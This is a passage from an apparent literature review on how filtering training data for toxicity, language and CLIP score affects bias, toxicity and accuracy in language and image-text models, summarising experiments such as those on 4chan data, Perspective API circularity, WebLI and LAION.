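In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to training data instead of removing it. They trained Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models at each step. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so a loss of clean text could not explain the results. As the share of 4chan rose, the models became steadily better at detecting toxicity and also wrote more toxic text. General knowledge improved with a moderate amount of 4chan, which agrees with the earlier finding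 that toxicity filters hurt question answering.

A weakness of this design is that the models with more 4chan text also had more text in total, and 4chan differs from C4 in style and subject as well as toxicity. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) addressed this by controlling for the type of text. They trained a nearly finished version of the same one-billion-parameter model on the last four billion tokens, with about 5% of the text replaced by Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. For a control model, they included only the harmless sentences from Reddit. They ran each version three times.

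The model trained on all the Reddit text generated more toxic text than the original model but was better at detecting toxicity. The model trained on only the harmless sentences was no better at detecting toxicity than the original, so the improvement came from the toxic sentences, not from the additional Reddit text. This is the clearest confirmation of the trade-off that Longpre and colleagues reported.

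Wang and colleagues also found a way around it. A language model normally learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. They changed the quantity that training minimises to

L = −Σ [(1 − lᵢ) log p(xᵢ) + lᵢ f(xᵢ)].

Here p(xᵢ) is the model's probability for token xᵢ given the earlier tokens, and lᵢ is 1 if a classifier marks the token as risky and 0 otherwise. In one version f is zero, so risky tokens remain in the model's input but it isn't trained to predict them. It is still trained to predict the harmless text that follows, such as a reply objecting to an insult, and understanding the insult helps with that. In the other version f is log(1 − p(xᵢ)), which penalises the model for giving a risky token high probability.

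Both versions recognised toxic text better than the model trained on it in the ordinary way, and neither produced noticeably more toxic text than the controls. The trade-off is therefore a result of ordinary training, in which a model can learn from a document only by learning to imitate it. The organisers of a curation benchmark such as DataComp-LM fix the training code, so contestants could not use this method and must still choose between keeping toxic documents and removing them.

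*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes the random-removal control that was missing in 2023. It uses very small models trained on a small collection of text in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the models' social bias and slightly worsened their general performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences hurt performance by the same amount but did not reduce bias as much. In this case, the performance loss came from having less text, while the reduction in bias came from removing toxicity.

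If the same holds for larger models, toxicity filters also hurt question answering partly because they leave less training data. However, removing 39% of C4 is a much bigger change than removing 3% of sentences. The study also had a language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely. Performance improved slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting model added its own biases.

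### Effects on dialect and on text about minorities

The tests by Longpre and colleagues don't show whether a filtered model works less well for particular groups. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues had already studied this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on filtered versions of C4. They removed documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively.

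A model's loss measures how well it predicts a text, with a lower loss meaning better prediction. The model trained on unfiltered data had nearly the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors (3.412 and 3.414). Filtering the data raised the loss more for the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the loss increased most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. The unfiltered model had a higher loss on tweets in African American English than on tweets in white-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

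The strictest filter also made the model much worse overall. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. A model less than a third of the size, trained on unfiltered C4, scored 41.9%. The mildest of the three filters lowered accuracy only to 48.5%, so the strictest one is a poor guide to ordinary practice. The strictest filter also discarded 78% of the documents, and there was no control with the same number removed at random. Some of the extra loss on dialect text could therefore come from having less training text, if a shortage of data hurts performance most on kinds of writing that are already rare.

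A small change in loss does not prove that a filter is harmless, either. Welbl and colleagues show this with a filter on a model's output instead of its training data. Suppose the filter rejects nearly every text about some group and accepts one with a probability of only ε. The loss on a text of n tokens about that group then rises by at most

−(ln ε) / n

per token. If the filter accepts one such text in 100 million, the increase on a 100-token text is at most 0.18. The model would almost never write about the group, but its loss would hardly show it. Filters on training data work differently, but the authors advise the same caution there. A large gap in loss between groups is evidence of bias, but a small one doesn't rule it out.

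Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found larger effects from methods that detoxify a model after pretraining. They either trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic comments or steered its word choices with a toxicity classifier. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and so grows quickly as the loss rises. With one steering method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

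The dialect comparison was better than those in most audits because it used pairs of tweets that expressed the same content in African American English and in white-aligned English, so differences in subject could not explain the results. Without detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions as on the white-aligned ones. At the highest setting of another steering method, it was almost 400 times as high. A setting that strong would make the model useless for most purposes, but the gap grew steadily as the strength increased.

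Human raters also found that the detoxified models went off topic more often and wrote less fluently when the prompt was in African American English than when it was in white-aligned English. Xu and colleagues trace this to the labelled comments used to train the classifiers. The people who labelled them were unfamiliar with the dialect, and because minority groups are often the targets of abuse, words for those groups appear in many toxic comments. A model trained on such labels learns to avoid the dialect and the words along with the toxicity. Pretraining filters use the same kind of labels and could well have the same effect, but this experiment didn't test them.

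### When one classifier filters and grades

Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the training data and to count toxic output. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls this circular. If Perspective wrongly rates some harmless text as toxic, the filter removes that text, the model writes less of it, and Perspective's count of toxic output falls, which looks like an improvement.

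For example, suppose Perspective flags 100 texts by a model trained on unfiltered data, of which 60 are abusive and 40 are harmless remarks about being gay. After the data is filtered and the model retrained, Perspective flags 30 abusive texts and 10 harmless ones. The toxicity score falls by 60%, but abuse falls by only 50%, and the model makes a quarter as many of the harmless remarks. Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective often misses hateful text that relies on implication, so that text stays in the training data and doesn't raise the model's toxicity score.

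Using Perspective both to filter the training data and to score the output can't account for the whole reduction in toxic generation. The banned-word list doesn't use Perspective, and it still lowered the score by 25.6% on C4 and by 28.0% on the Pile. When Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate the output, they too found the filtered models less toxic. The identification tests avoid the problem because their labels come from other sources. But the circularity makes some comparisons unfair. At a threshold of 0.5, the Perspective filter beat the word list by nine percentage points while keeping slightly less data, and some of that advantage may be due to Perspective having also scored the output.

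Human ratings suggest that Perspective scores can also understate how much detoxification reduces toxicity. After Welbl and colleagues applied strong detoxification, people judged most of the texts with very high Perspective scores to be harmless, so genuine abuse had fallen faster than false alarms. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's flagged texts and in 30.2% of those from the most strictly filtered model. A developer who kept trying to lower the score from that point would therefore mostly be teaching the model not to mention gay people.

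The dialect results also depend on whether Perspective or human raters score the text. By Perspective's scores, the strictly filtered model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, and the difference was well within the margin of error. The human ratings covered only 100 texts per group, but they do not support the gap in Perspective's scores.

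Using different classifiers to filter and to grade helps only if they make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues filtered with one classifier and scored the output with another, Jigsaw's Perspective. Their identification test also uses comments that Jigsaw collected, so the tests still rely on Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

### The end of Perspective

The toxic-generation tests can be repeated exactly only while Perspective is available. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw accepted requests for access only until February and offers no help with moving to another tool.

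Toxicity scores were already hard to reproduce exactly, because Jigsaw retrained the Perspective classifier without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Pozzobon and colleagues that rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, which halved the number of toxic prompts. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 models on a widely used toxicity leaderboard. A difference in scores between two papers may therefore reflect a change in Perspective rather than a difference between the models.

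Thresholds are also hard to compare between studies. Welbl and colleagues kept 85% of C4 at a threshold of 0.2, while Longpre and colleagues kept only 61% at the milder threshold of 0.3. The main reason may be that Welbl and colleagues used a copy of C4 that had already been filtered with the banned-word list, but a change in the classifier could have contributed. The share of data removed describes a filter's strength better than its threshold does, although that share also depends on how toxic the starting data was.

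Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million short texts from 77 datasets, so that researchers can compare new classifiers with Perspective. The archive has no scores for text from new models, so to compare a future model with those from 2023, researchers would need the older models or their saved output, and would have to score the old and new output with a different classifier. Several are available, but Hartmann and colleagues judge that none has both a clear definition of what it measures and a fixed, citable version. They recommend human ratings where possible, and otherwise a classifier with downloadable weights, which at least can't change between experiments.

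## Controlled image-text training on English-only and worldwide data

Hong and colleagues found that DataComp's CLIP filter removes most captions in languages other than English, but they didn't train models on the remaining data. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained models to test a simpler filter that keeps only images with English captions. This filter raised scores on the most widely used tests but lowered them on photographs from poorer and non-Western places.

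### Three versions of one dataset

The data came from WebLI, a private Google collection of images with text from the public web. Pouget and colleagues made an English-only version, a worldwide version with captions in their original languages, and a translated version, which is the worldwide one with every caption in English.

They trained SigLIP models, which have an image encoder and a text encoder like CLIP's but learn from a different loss. For each image and caption in a batch, the loss is

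log(1 + exp(z(−t x·y + b))).

Here x and y are the vectors for the image and the caption, z is 1 if they belong together and −1 if they don't, and the model learns t and b during training. Pouget and colleagues trained each model on 10 billion image-text pairs. They trained three models on each version of the data, with different random seeds, to test whether differences were larger than chance would produce.

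The table shows average accuracy in percent. For COCO, a set of captioned photographs, it shows how often the model ranked the right match first.

| Test | English-only | Worldwide | Translated | Translated minus English-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 43.84 | 46.18 | 49.46 | +5.62 |
| Dollar Street | 48.52 | 48.82 | 49.96 | +1.44 |
| GeoDE | 91.82 | 92.00 | 92.84 | +1.02 |
| MaRVL | 68.30 | 69.09 | 69.96 | +1.66 |
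| ImageNet | 70.36 | 66.81 | 68.23 | −2.13 |
| COCO, image to text | 59.28 | 55.81 | 54.00 | −5.28 |
| COCO, text to image | 42.91 | 38.09 | 37.78 | −5.13 |

All seven differences in the last column are statistically significant. The landmark test has 1,542 photographs from 84 countries, and MaRVL covers concepts chosen by native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish. ImageNet and COCO consist mostly of pictures from a few Western countries. The English-only models tended to mistake foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries. For example, they mistook Iran's Milad Tower for Canada's CN Tower.

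### Which dataset a leaderboard would choose

A leaderboard that averaged ImageNet and the two COCO results would rank English-only data first, by 57.5 to 53.3, while an average of the other four tests would rank translated data first, by 65.6 to 63.1. Averaging all seven would still put English-only data slightly ahead, by 60.7 to 60.3, because translated data does so much worse on COCO. So adding diversity tests to an average may not change which data ranks first, even when they outnumber the other tests. DataComp gives Dollar Street and GeoDE much less weight than this seven-test average does.

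Pouget and colleagues tested whether a good quality filter would remove the conflict, since unfiltered worldwide data might simply be noisier. Their filter, trained on worldwide data, removed about 60% of the pairs. They then trained one model on English-only data and one on translated data, using a billion pairs for each. The model trained on translated data was still better on Dollar Street (by 2.2 points) and landmarks (by 2.5 points), and still worse on COCO (by 2.9 and 3.9 points). Its loss on ImageNet shrank to 0.6 points and its gain on GeoDE almost disappeared, but each model was trained only once, so differences that small could be due to chance.

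### Results by income

With English-only data, accuracy on Dollar Street was 29.9% for households with less than $200 a month and 62.4% for those with more than $1,998, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated worldwide data, the gap was 27.4 points. The average gain of 1.44 points understates the benefit to poorer households, which gained more than richer ones. Accuracy rose in Africa and South America and fell in North America and Europe.

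Dropping the English filter closed only about a sixth of the income gap, so most of the gap must have other causes, probably including labels that don't fit objects in poor homes well.

### Separating the images from the translation

Without translation, worldwide data raised the Dollar Street score by only 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error. Translating the captions added another 1.1 points. But the English-only and translated models both learned entirely from English text, so the 1.44-point difference between them comes mainly from which images and captions they saw.

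The untranslated model is at a disadvantage on this test because the class names are in English and much of its training text was in other languages. On Dollar Street, the gain from more varied images and the loss from less English text nearly cancel out. On landmarks, the images matter more, and even untranslated data raised the score by 2.3 points.

In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) found that translating captions in DataComp's medium pool helped only when it changed which images passed the filter. They first selected the best 20% of pairs with a filter that compares images with their original captions. Translating the captions of those pairs lowered ImageNet accuracy from 31.6% to 30.4%, and accuracy in GeoDE's worst region from 68.8% to 66.8%. Translating the whole pool before filtering let in images that the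 filter had rejected for their foreign captions, and raised the scores to 32.9% and 70.9%.

### Geo-localization

Pouget and colleagues also propose a new test, few-shot geo-localization, which measures how well a model's image vectors reveal where a photograph was taken. They keep the trained image encoder fixed and give a simple linear classifier 5, 10 or 25 labelled photographs from each country or region. The classifier's weights are

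W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where each row of X is an image's vector, Y records the correct locations, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls a penalty on large weights. The classifier then guesses the locations of new photographs.

This test can reveal differences that don't show up in GeoDE's ordinary object-recognition test. The English-only models already recognise 91.8% of GeoDE's objects, so no dataset could improve that score by more than about eight points. Naming the country in which a GeoDE photograph was taken leaves far more room for improvement. With 25 examples per country, accuracy was 23.2% for English-only data, 37.1% for worldwide data and 36.5% for translated data. On Dollar Street, the figures were 24.4%, 30.1% and 29.2%. The untranslated and translated models score about the same because the test doesn't use the text encoder. This is more evidence that the images themselves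 make a difference.

Tests of multilingual ability are not a good substitute. XM3600 has photographs from 36 language areas, with captions by native speakers. Pouget and colleagues tested image-text matching with English versions of the captions and found no significant differences between the three datasets. They think this is because many non-Western photographs look like tourists' pictures, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world show cars. Yet on the same collection, geo-localization accuracy was 26.0% with English-only data and 33.9% with translated data.

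However, geo-localization is a limited measure of fairness, because a model can contain enough information to tell a kitchen in Nigeria from one in France and still fail to recognise the stove in either. A drop in the score is a sensitive sign that a filter has removed regional variety, but an object recognition test is needed to show whether the model works less well for anyone as a result.

### Finishing with English data

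As a remedy, Pouget and colleagues suggest training on worldwide data first and finishing with a short period on English-only data. The next table shows accuracy in percent for several ways of combining the two, where "worldwide" means the translated version.

| Training data | ImageNet | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| English-only throughout | 70.4 | 43.8 |
| Worldwide throughout | 68.2 | 49.5 |
| Worldwide, then English for the last sixth | 70.3 | 45.9 |
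| English, then worldwide for the last third | 68.4 | 49.2 |
| Five parts English to one part worldwide, mixed | 70.3 | 46.4 |

Finishing training on English-only data recovered almost all of the loss on ImageNet but kept only 2.1 of the 5.6 points gained on landmarks. These figures don't show whether the income gap stayed narrower.

When Pouget and colleagues tried the reverse order, switching from English-only to worldwide data for the last third of training, the landmark score rose almost to that of a model trained on worldwide data throughout, but ImageNet accuracy fell by two points. These results only partly support their argument that the reverse order is worse because a model that starts with English-only data can't catch up on diversity.

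Mixing the two datasets from the start did about as well as finishing with English-only data. But mixing requires training a new model, which takes about twelve times as much compute as adding 50,000 steps of English-only training to an existing worldwide model. In a contest like DataComp, mixing is more practical because contestants can't switch datasets partway through training.

### Whether worldwide data still costs English accuracy

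When the number of training examples is fixed, every foreign caption takes the place of an English one. The loss on ImageNet might therefore come from seeing less English, not from any harm done by the other data. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, tested this with larger models and a different method of curation. They match each caption against a list of concepts in its own language, taken from Wikipedia and the dictionary database WordNet, and sample fewer of the common ones. If n captions match a concept, each is kept for that concept with probability

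min(1, t/n).

The threshold t differs between languages so that rare concepts make up about 6% of matches in each. In a trial with a small model, using the English threshold for every language gave 61.1% accuracy on ImageNet, while separate thresholds gave 64.7%. English-only data gave 67.5%, so separate thresholds recovered more than half of the lost accuracy.

English captions make up 44% of the worldwide dataset. Chuang and colleagues therefore had to show a model trained on worldwide data 2.3 times as many examples for it to see as much English as an English-only model. The table gives their results in percent for two model sizes. The DataComp column is an average over 37 of DataComp's tests.

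| Model and data | Examples seen | ImageNet | DataComp | Landmarks | Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, English-only | 13 billion | 79.5 | 66.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Large, worldwide | 29 billion | 78.8 | 63.5 | not reported | not reported |
| Huge, English-only | 13 billion | 80.4 | 68.7 | 52.8 | 37.2 |
| Huge, worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5 | 67.2 | 65.8 | 37.2 |
| Huge, worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3 | 69.6 | 69.0 | 37.9 |

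With equal training, the huge model scored higher on ImageNet and DataComp with English-only data, although worldwide data raised its landmark score by 13 points. It scored higher on both benchmarks with worldwide data only when it also had 2.3 times as much training. The large model scored lower on both with worldwide data, even with the extra training.

Chuang and colleagues conclude that English and worldwide data help each other once the model is big enough. They may be right, but they did not train an English-only model on as many examples (29 billion), so some of the improvement could come from longer training. Based on these results, the English filter would still score higher on a curation benchmark with a fixed training budget.

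The accuracy loss from worldwide data seems to shrink as models grow. With equal training, worldwide data lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.8 points in the small model and by 0.9 in the huge one. Benchmarks that use small models to save money may therefore overstate how much diverse data lowers accuracy. There is similar evidence from other kinds of model. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) reports that adding languages lowered English scores in models that read text as images, and that a larger model more than recovered the loss. *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found no loss of English accuracy in models that write answers to questions about pictures.

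In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the English filter lowered even the scores it is supposed to raise. The model trained on English-only data scored 28.3% on ImageNet and averaged 32.7% over DataComp's 38 tests, compared with 32.9% and 35.9% for the model trained on the best pairs from the fully translated pool. The likely reason is that the best English-only selection had only 16 million pairs, while the best translated one had 25.6 million, so the English-only model repeated its data more often. WebLI has billions of English pairs, so an English filter there still leaves plenty of variety.

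### A hundred billion pairs, and CLIP filtering

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared training on 10 billion and 100 billion unique worldwide image-text pairs, keeping the amount of training the same. For the largest model, ImageNet accuracy rose only from 74.4% to 75.1%, and COCO image-to-text retrieval fell by half a point. Accuracy at naming the country of a Dollar Street photograph rose from 40.9% to 46.3%, a gain that an evaluation using only ImageNet and COCO would have missed.

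Additional data barely changed the gap between the richest and poorest homes, which stayed between 29 and 33 points across three model sizes and three amounts of data. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs changed the gap by less than a point at every model size and widened it at one of the three, although Wang and colleagues say that more data reduces such gaps overall.

Giving rare languages more weight had a clearer benefit. Seven languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, together made up 0.8% of the data, and Wang and colleagues raised each one's share to 1%. In a mid-sized model trained on the 100-billion-pair dataset, accuracy at naming the country where GeoDE photographs were taken rose by 4.5 points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.3 points.

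Another experiment compared two models, each trained on a set of five billion English image-text pairs, one chosen by CLIP score and the other at random. After 30 billion training examples, the CLIP-filtered model was 0.4 points better on ImageNet and 3.0 points better on COCO image-to-text retrieval. It was 2.1 points worse on Dollar Street, 2.2 points worse on landmarks and 10.3 points worse at naming the country of Dollar Street photographs. CLIP filtering therefore reduces diversity even among images with English captions.

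The length of training also changes the result. After one billion examples, the CLIP-filtered model was 3.5 points ahead on ImageNet and one point ahead on Dollar Street. A short benchmark run would not have revealed the harm on Dollar Street, which appeared only with longer training. Each result comes from a single run, but the filtered model was behind on Dollar Street at all four later checkpoints.

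The same experiment shows why a smaller accuracy gap between rich and poor homes isn't always an improvement. CLIP filtering reduced the gap from 32.7 to 30.1 points, but it did so by lowering accuracy in every income band (0.8 points in the poorest homes and 3.4 in the richest). This decline would show up in worst-group accuracy but not in the gap.

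## Comparisons across released image-text models

Experiments like the one by Pouget and colleagues compare two or three datasets at a time. To compare dozens, researchers test models that others have already released. They have mainly used this approach to find out whether datasets tuned for benchmark accuracy produce more biased models. The answer so far depends on the measure of bias, and one highly tuned dataset does worst on one measure and best on another.

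### How association tests define bias

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compares 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. It measures intrinsic bias, the bias in a model's vectors before anyone applies the model to a task. Its tests imitate a psychological test of how quickly people link a group with pleasant or unpleasant things.

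Each test uses two sets of targets, X and Y, such as faces of White and Black people. It also uses a set of pleasant items A and a set of unpleasant items B. The pleasant images include lakes and dogs, and the unpleasant ones include fires and dead bodies. For any target w, the model's preference for the pleasant items is

s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B,

where cos is cosine similarity. The effect size is

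d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

A d of 0 means the model links both groups equally with pleasant things, and a d of 1 means the groups' averages are one standard deviation apart. Ghate and colleagues ordered each pair so that a positive d matches a known human association. They expected models to link pleasant things more strongly with White people, young people, women, flowers (compared with insects) and musical instruments (compared with weapons).

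Each model was given 26 such tests, which used images, text or one of each. The average effect was 1.49 for instruments and weapons and 1.34 for flowers and insects. It was much smaller for gender (0.36) and race (0.25), and almost zero for age. The race results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.55.

### Which datasets go with higher scores

Ghate and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of the dataset from those of architecture, parameter count and amount of data. Only the choice of dataset had a significant effect. The coefficients in the table measure how much higher a model's d tends to be than that of models trained on CC12M, a set of 12 million image-text pairs.

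| Dataset family | Source of the data | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| DFN | Pairs that a trained filtering network chose from DataComp's pool | 0.608 |
| CommonPool | DataComp's candidate pool and subsets of it | 0.399 |
| Merged-2B | LAION-2B plus another web collection | 0.396 |
| WebLI | Google's multilingual web collection | 0.387 |
| DataComp | Filtered selections from CommonPool | 0.360 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | Web pairs that match a list of common terms | 0.351 |
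| LAION | Web pairs that passed CLIP filtering | 0.333 |
| MetaCLIP | Web pairs balanced across a list of concepts | 0.314 |

Ghate and colleagues conclude that filters designed to raise accuracy tend to increase bias, and that filters based on neural networks increase it most. DFN fits this conclusion. The other seven families have similar coefficients, between 0.31 and 0.40, although their curators filtered them in very different ways. If filtering the pool had increased bias, DataComp's coefficient should be higher than CommonPool's, but it is slightly lower. This comparison is less clear, however, because Ghate and colleagues count versions of CommonPool as filtered too.

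All eight coefficients are large partly because CC12M is an unusual baseline. Its curators replaced people's names with a "person" token, and Ghate and colleagues chose it as the baseline because they expected it to have the least bias.

The regression combines all 26 tests, eight of which are about flowers, insects, musical instruments and weapons. A dataset could therefore get a high coefficient partly because models trained on it rate weapons as less pleasant than instruments. The regression also uses the signed value of d, so a model with a d of 0 on a race test counts as more biased than one with a d of −0.3, even though the model with 0 treats the two groups equally.

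### Bias and performance

The same problem affects the paper's best-known result, that intrinsic bias often correlates at between 0.3 and 0.8 with performance, which Ghate and colleagues measured on 35 classification and retrieval tasks. Most of the high correlations come from the tests about objects, with 0.71 to 0.82 for instruments and weapons and 0.44 to 0.69 for flowers and insects. A model that recognises weapons well is likely to place them near other unpleasant things, which few people would call a social bias.

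For tests about people, Ghate and colleagues report only one positive correlation between performance and bias, 0.35 for race when both the people and the pleasant items were images. Performance therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in bias on that test. For gender they found two negative correlations, −0.51 and −0.27, so better-performing models linked women less strongly with pleasant things, relative to men. Average scores on those gender tests favoured women, so a small decline would bring a typical model closer to treating the two equally, although Ghate and colleagues describe the trend as a possible new stereotype in favour of men.

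### A measure on which curated data does better

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 released models, trained on 24 datasets, for reliance on misleading cues. In the CelebA test, models judge whether a celebrity has blond hair. Few of the men do, so a model that relies on gender will do badly on blond men. In the UrbanCars test, models judge whether a car is a city or a country type, using composite images where the background and a nearby object may both point to the wrong answer. The score on each test is worst-group accuracy.

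Models trained on curated datasets did better on both CelebA and UrbanCars. Those trained on DFN-5B, the larger DFN dataset, had the highest average on CelebA, at 86.2%, and on ImageNet. On UrbanCars, models trained on DFNDR-2B, an extended version of DFN, averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on a similar amount of unfiltered web data.

Sarridis and colleagues go too far in attributing that gap of almost 25 points to curation alone, because the averages cover models with different architectures and DFNDR's curators did more than filter the pairs. Better evidence comes from seven groups of models that differ only in their training data, where curated and larger datasets also tended to do better.

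DFN therefore has the worst result in one study and one of the best in the other. Both results can be right, because a model may link a group with unpleasant things and still label pictures of that group correctly. UrbanCars also does not concern people. A curation benchmark that reported only one of these measures would misrepresent DFN.

### From LAION-400M to LAION-2B

Other studies compare two datasets from the same source. LAION-400M has about 400 million image-text pairs, and LAION-2B has about 2.3 billion with English captions. The curators used a lower CLIP threshold for LAION-2B.

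In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran a hate-speech classifier on 16 million captions from LAION-400M and LAION-2B. It flagged 0.298% of the LAION-400M captions and 0.344% of the LAION-2B captions as hateful, targeted or aggressive. They report an increase of nearly 12%, which is cautious because it compares the top of the LAION-400M confidence interval with the bottom of the LAION-2B one. The central estimates differ by 15%, or about one extra flagged caption in every 2,200.

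The relaxed threshold may be the cause, but Birhane and colleagues also suggest that the larger crawl drew on worse parts of the web. They found that removing explicit images would not solve the problem. Among pairs whose images passed LAION's recommended safety cut-off, the classifier still rated 0.24% of captions as probably hateful.

The earlier paper *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) studied the effect on models. It used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and has reported their own race and gender. A model had to choose one of eight labels for each face: "human being", four kinds of animal label, "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". For the largest architecture tested, training on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M raised ImageNet accuracy from 73.9% to 75.4% but lowered the share of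 faces labelled "human being" from 18.6% to 9.4%.

A follow-up, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), added smaller models and found the opposite trend in them. The table shows the percentage of men's portraits that each model labelled "criminal", first for the version trained on LAION-400M and then for the version trained on LAION-2B.

| Model | Parameters | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
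|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 151 million | 99 → 80 | 98 → 51 | 89 → 33 | 89 → 10 |
| ViT-B-16 | 150 million | 89 → 49 | 84 → 38 | 63 → 27 | 42 → 10 |
| ViT-L-14 | 428 million | 12 → 77 | 2 → 71 | 8 → 61 | 0 → 29 |

In the large model, the rate rose by 65 percentage points for Black men, 69 for Latino men and 53 for White men, so much of the change was a general shift towards the word "criminal". In ViT-B-32, the rate fell by 20 points for Black men and 47 for Latino men. With LAION-2B, all three models used the label most for Black men.

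The table also omits the other labels the models assigned. In the large model, the share of Black men labelled "suspicious person" fell by about as much as the share labelled "criminal" rose, and "human being" gained only one point, so the larger dataset had mostly replaced one insulting label with another. The harm was clearer for women. The share labelled "human being" fell by 56 points for White women, 41 for Latina women and 15 for Black women. Counting all the insulting labels together would have been a better measure than counting "criminal" alone.

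The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data either. Going by the names of the released models, the large LAION-2B model trained on 32 billion examples, while the LAION-400M model made 32 passes over its data, or about 13 billion examples. Birhane and colleagues say that batch size and training length probably influenced the results, and that different labels or wording could easily reverse them. Their study is good evidence that adding data doesn't reliably remove such labels, but weak evidence about how the added data changes them. As with DataComp's face tests, there are also very few training runs for each dataset and architecture.

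### Tracing bias to particular images

Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in LAION-400M, which provides a more direct link between data and models. Three multimodal models labelled a sample for gender and race, and the researchers trained classifiers on the cases where the models agreed. About 42% of the people appeared to be men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed.

They estimated that the share of women in matching images explains 60–70% of the variation in models' gender bias by fitting a straight line to about 2,600 words for kinds of people. For CLIP, they measured bias by how much closer each word was to pictures of women than to pictures of men, and the line explained 57% to 71% of the variation, depending on the pictures. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it explained 63% and 64%. More flexible curves added only one to three percentage points.

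Among studies of released models, this is the best evidence that models learn gender stereotypes from how often words and people appear together. The 60–70% figure measures how well the data predicts which words lean male or female. It would stay the same if a model doubled the strength of every stereotype, so it doesn't show that balancing the images would remove 60–70% of the bias. The result also doesn't tie the bias to one dataset, because counts from LAION-400M predicted Stable Diffusion's associations about as well as CLIP's, even though Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of the larger LAION-5B. Most web collections probably contain similar stereotypes, so counts from one will predict models trained on another.

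### Whether the bias carries over to later tasks

Intrinsic bias matters to users only if it affects what a model does. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested whether it affects search when models receive no further training. In one experiment, they took 1,000 images of Black women and measured how strongly the model linked each one with pleasant words. They had the model retrieve the 500 closest words for each image and averaged people's ratings of how pleasant those words were. Across 114 analyses of this kind with three models, the average correlation between intrinsic bias and bias in the search results was 0.83.

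A high correlation is unsurprising because the same vectors determine both numbers. Ghate and colleagues point out that the correlation still varied between groups and was weaker for under-represented ones. It was also stronger in larger and better models.

The link seems to disappear when developers build a new system on top of CLIP. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, took ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias and connected each one to the same language model. They kept both parts fixed and trained a small network between them to answer questions about images and write captions. None of the 28 correlations between bias before and after this training was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61.

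Ramos and colleagues think the language model is responsible. Each connecting network has to translate CLIP's vectors into a form that the same language model can use, so the systems end up alike. The average similarity between their representations rose from 0.940 to 0.994.

With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Because it used different bias measures from the association tests, it also doesn't directly test whether a high d predicts later bias. Still, a curation benchmark that tests only CLIP models may reveal little about the fairness of a chatbot that uses one of them to process images.

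Ramos and colleagues also found that the ranking of models depends on the test images. One model had the fourth-lowest gender bias on a whole collection but the highest on that collection's pictures of people with guitars.

### What would separate the explanations

Released datasets such as DFN and WebLI differ in source, size, language and filter at once, and a regression can't fully separate factors that nearly always change together. Ghate and colleagues had to group datasets into families because the regression failed when they entered each dataset separately. This grouping hid differences between filters within a family.

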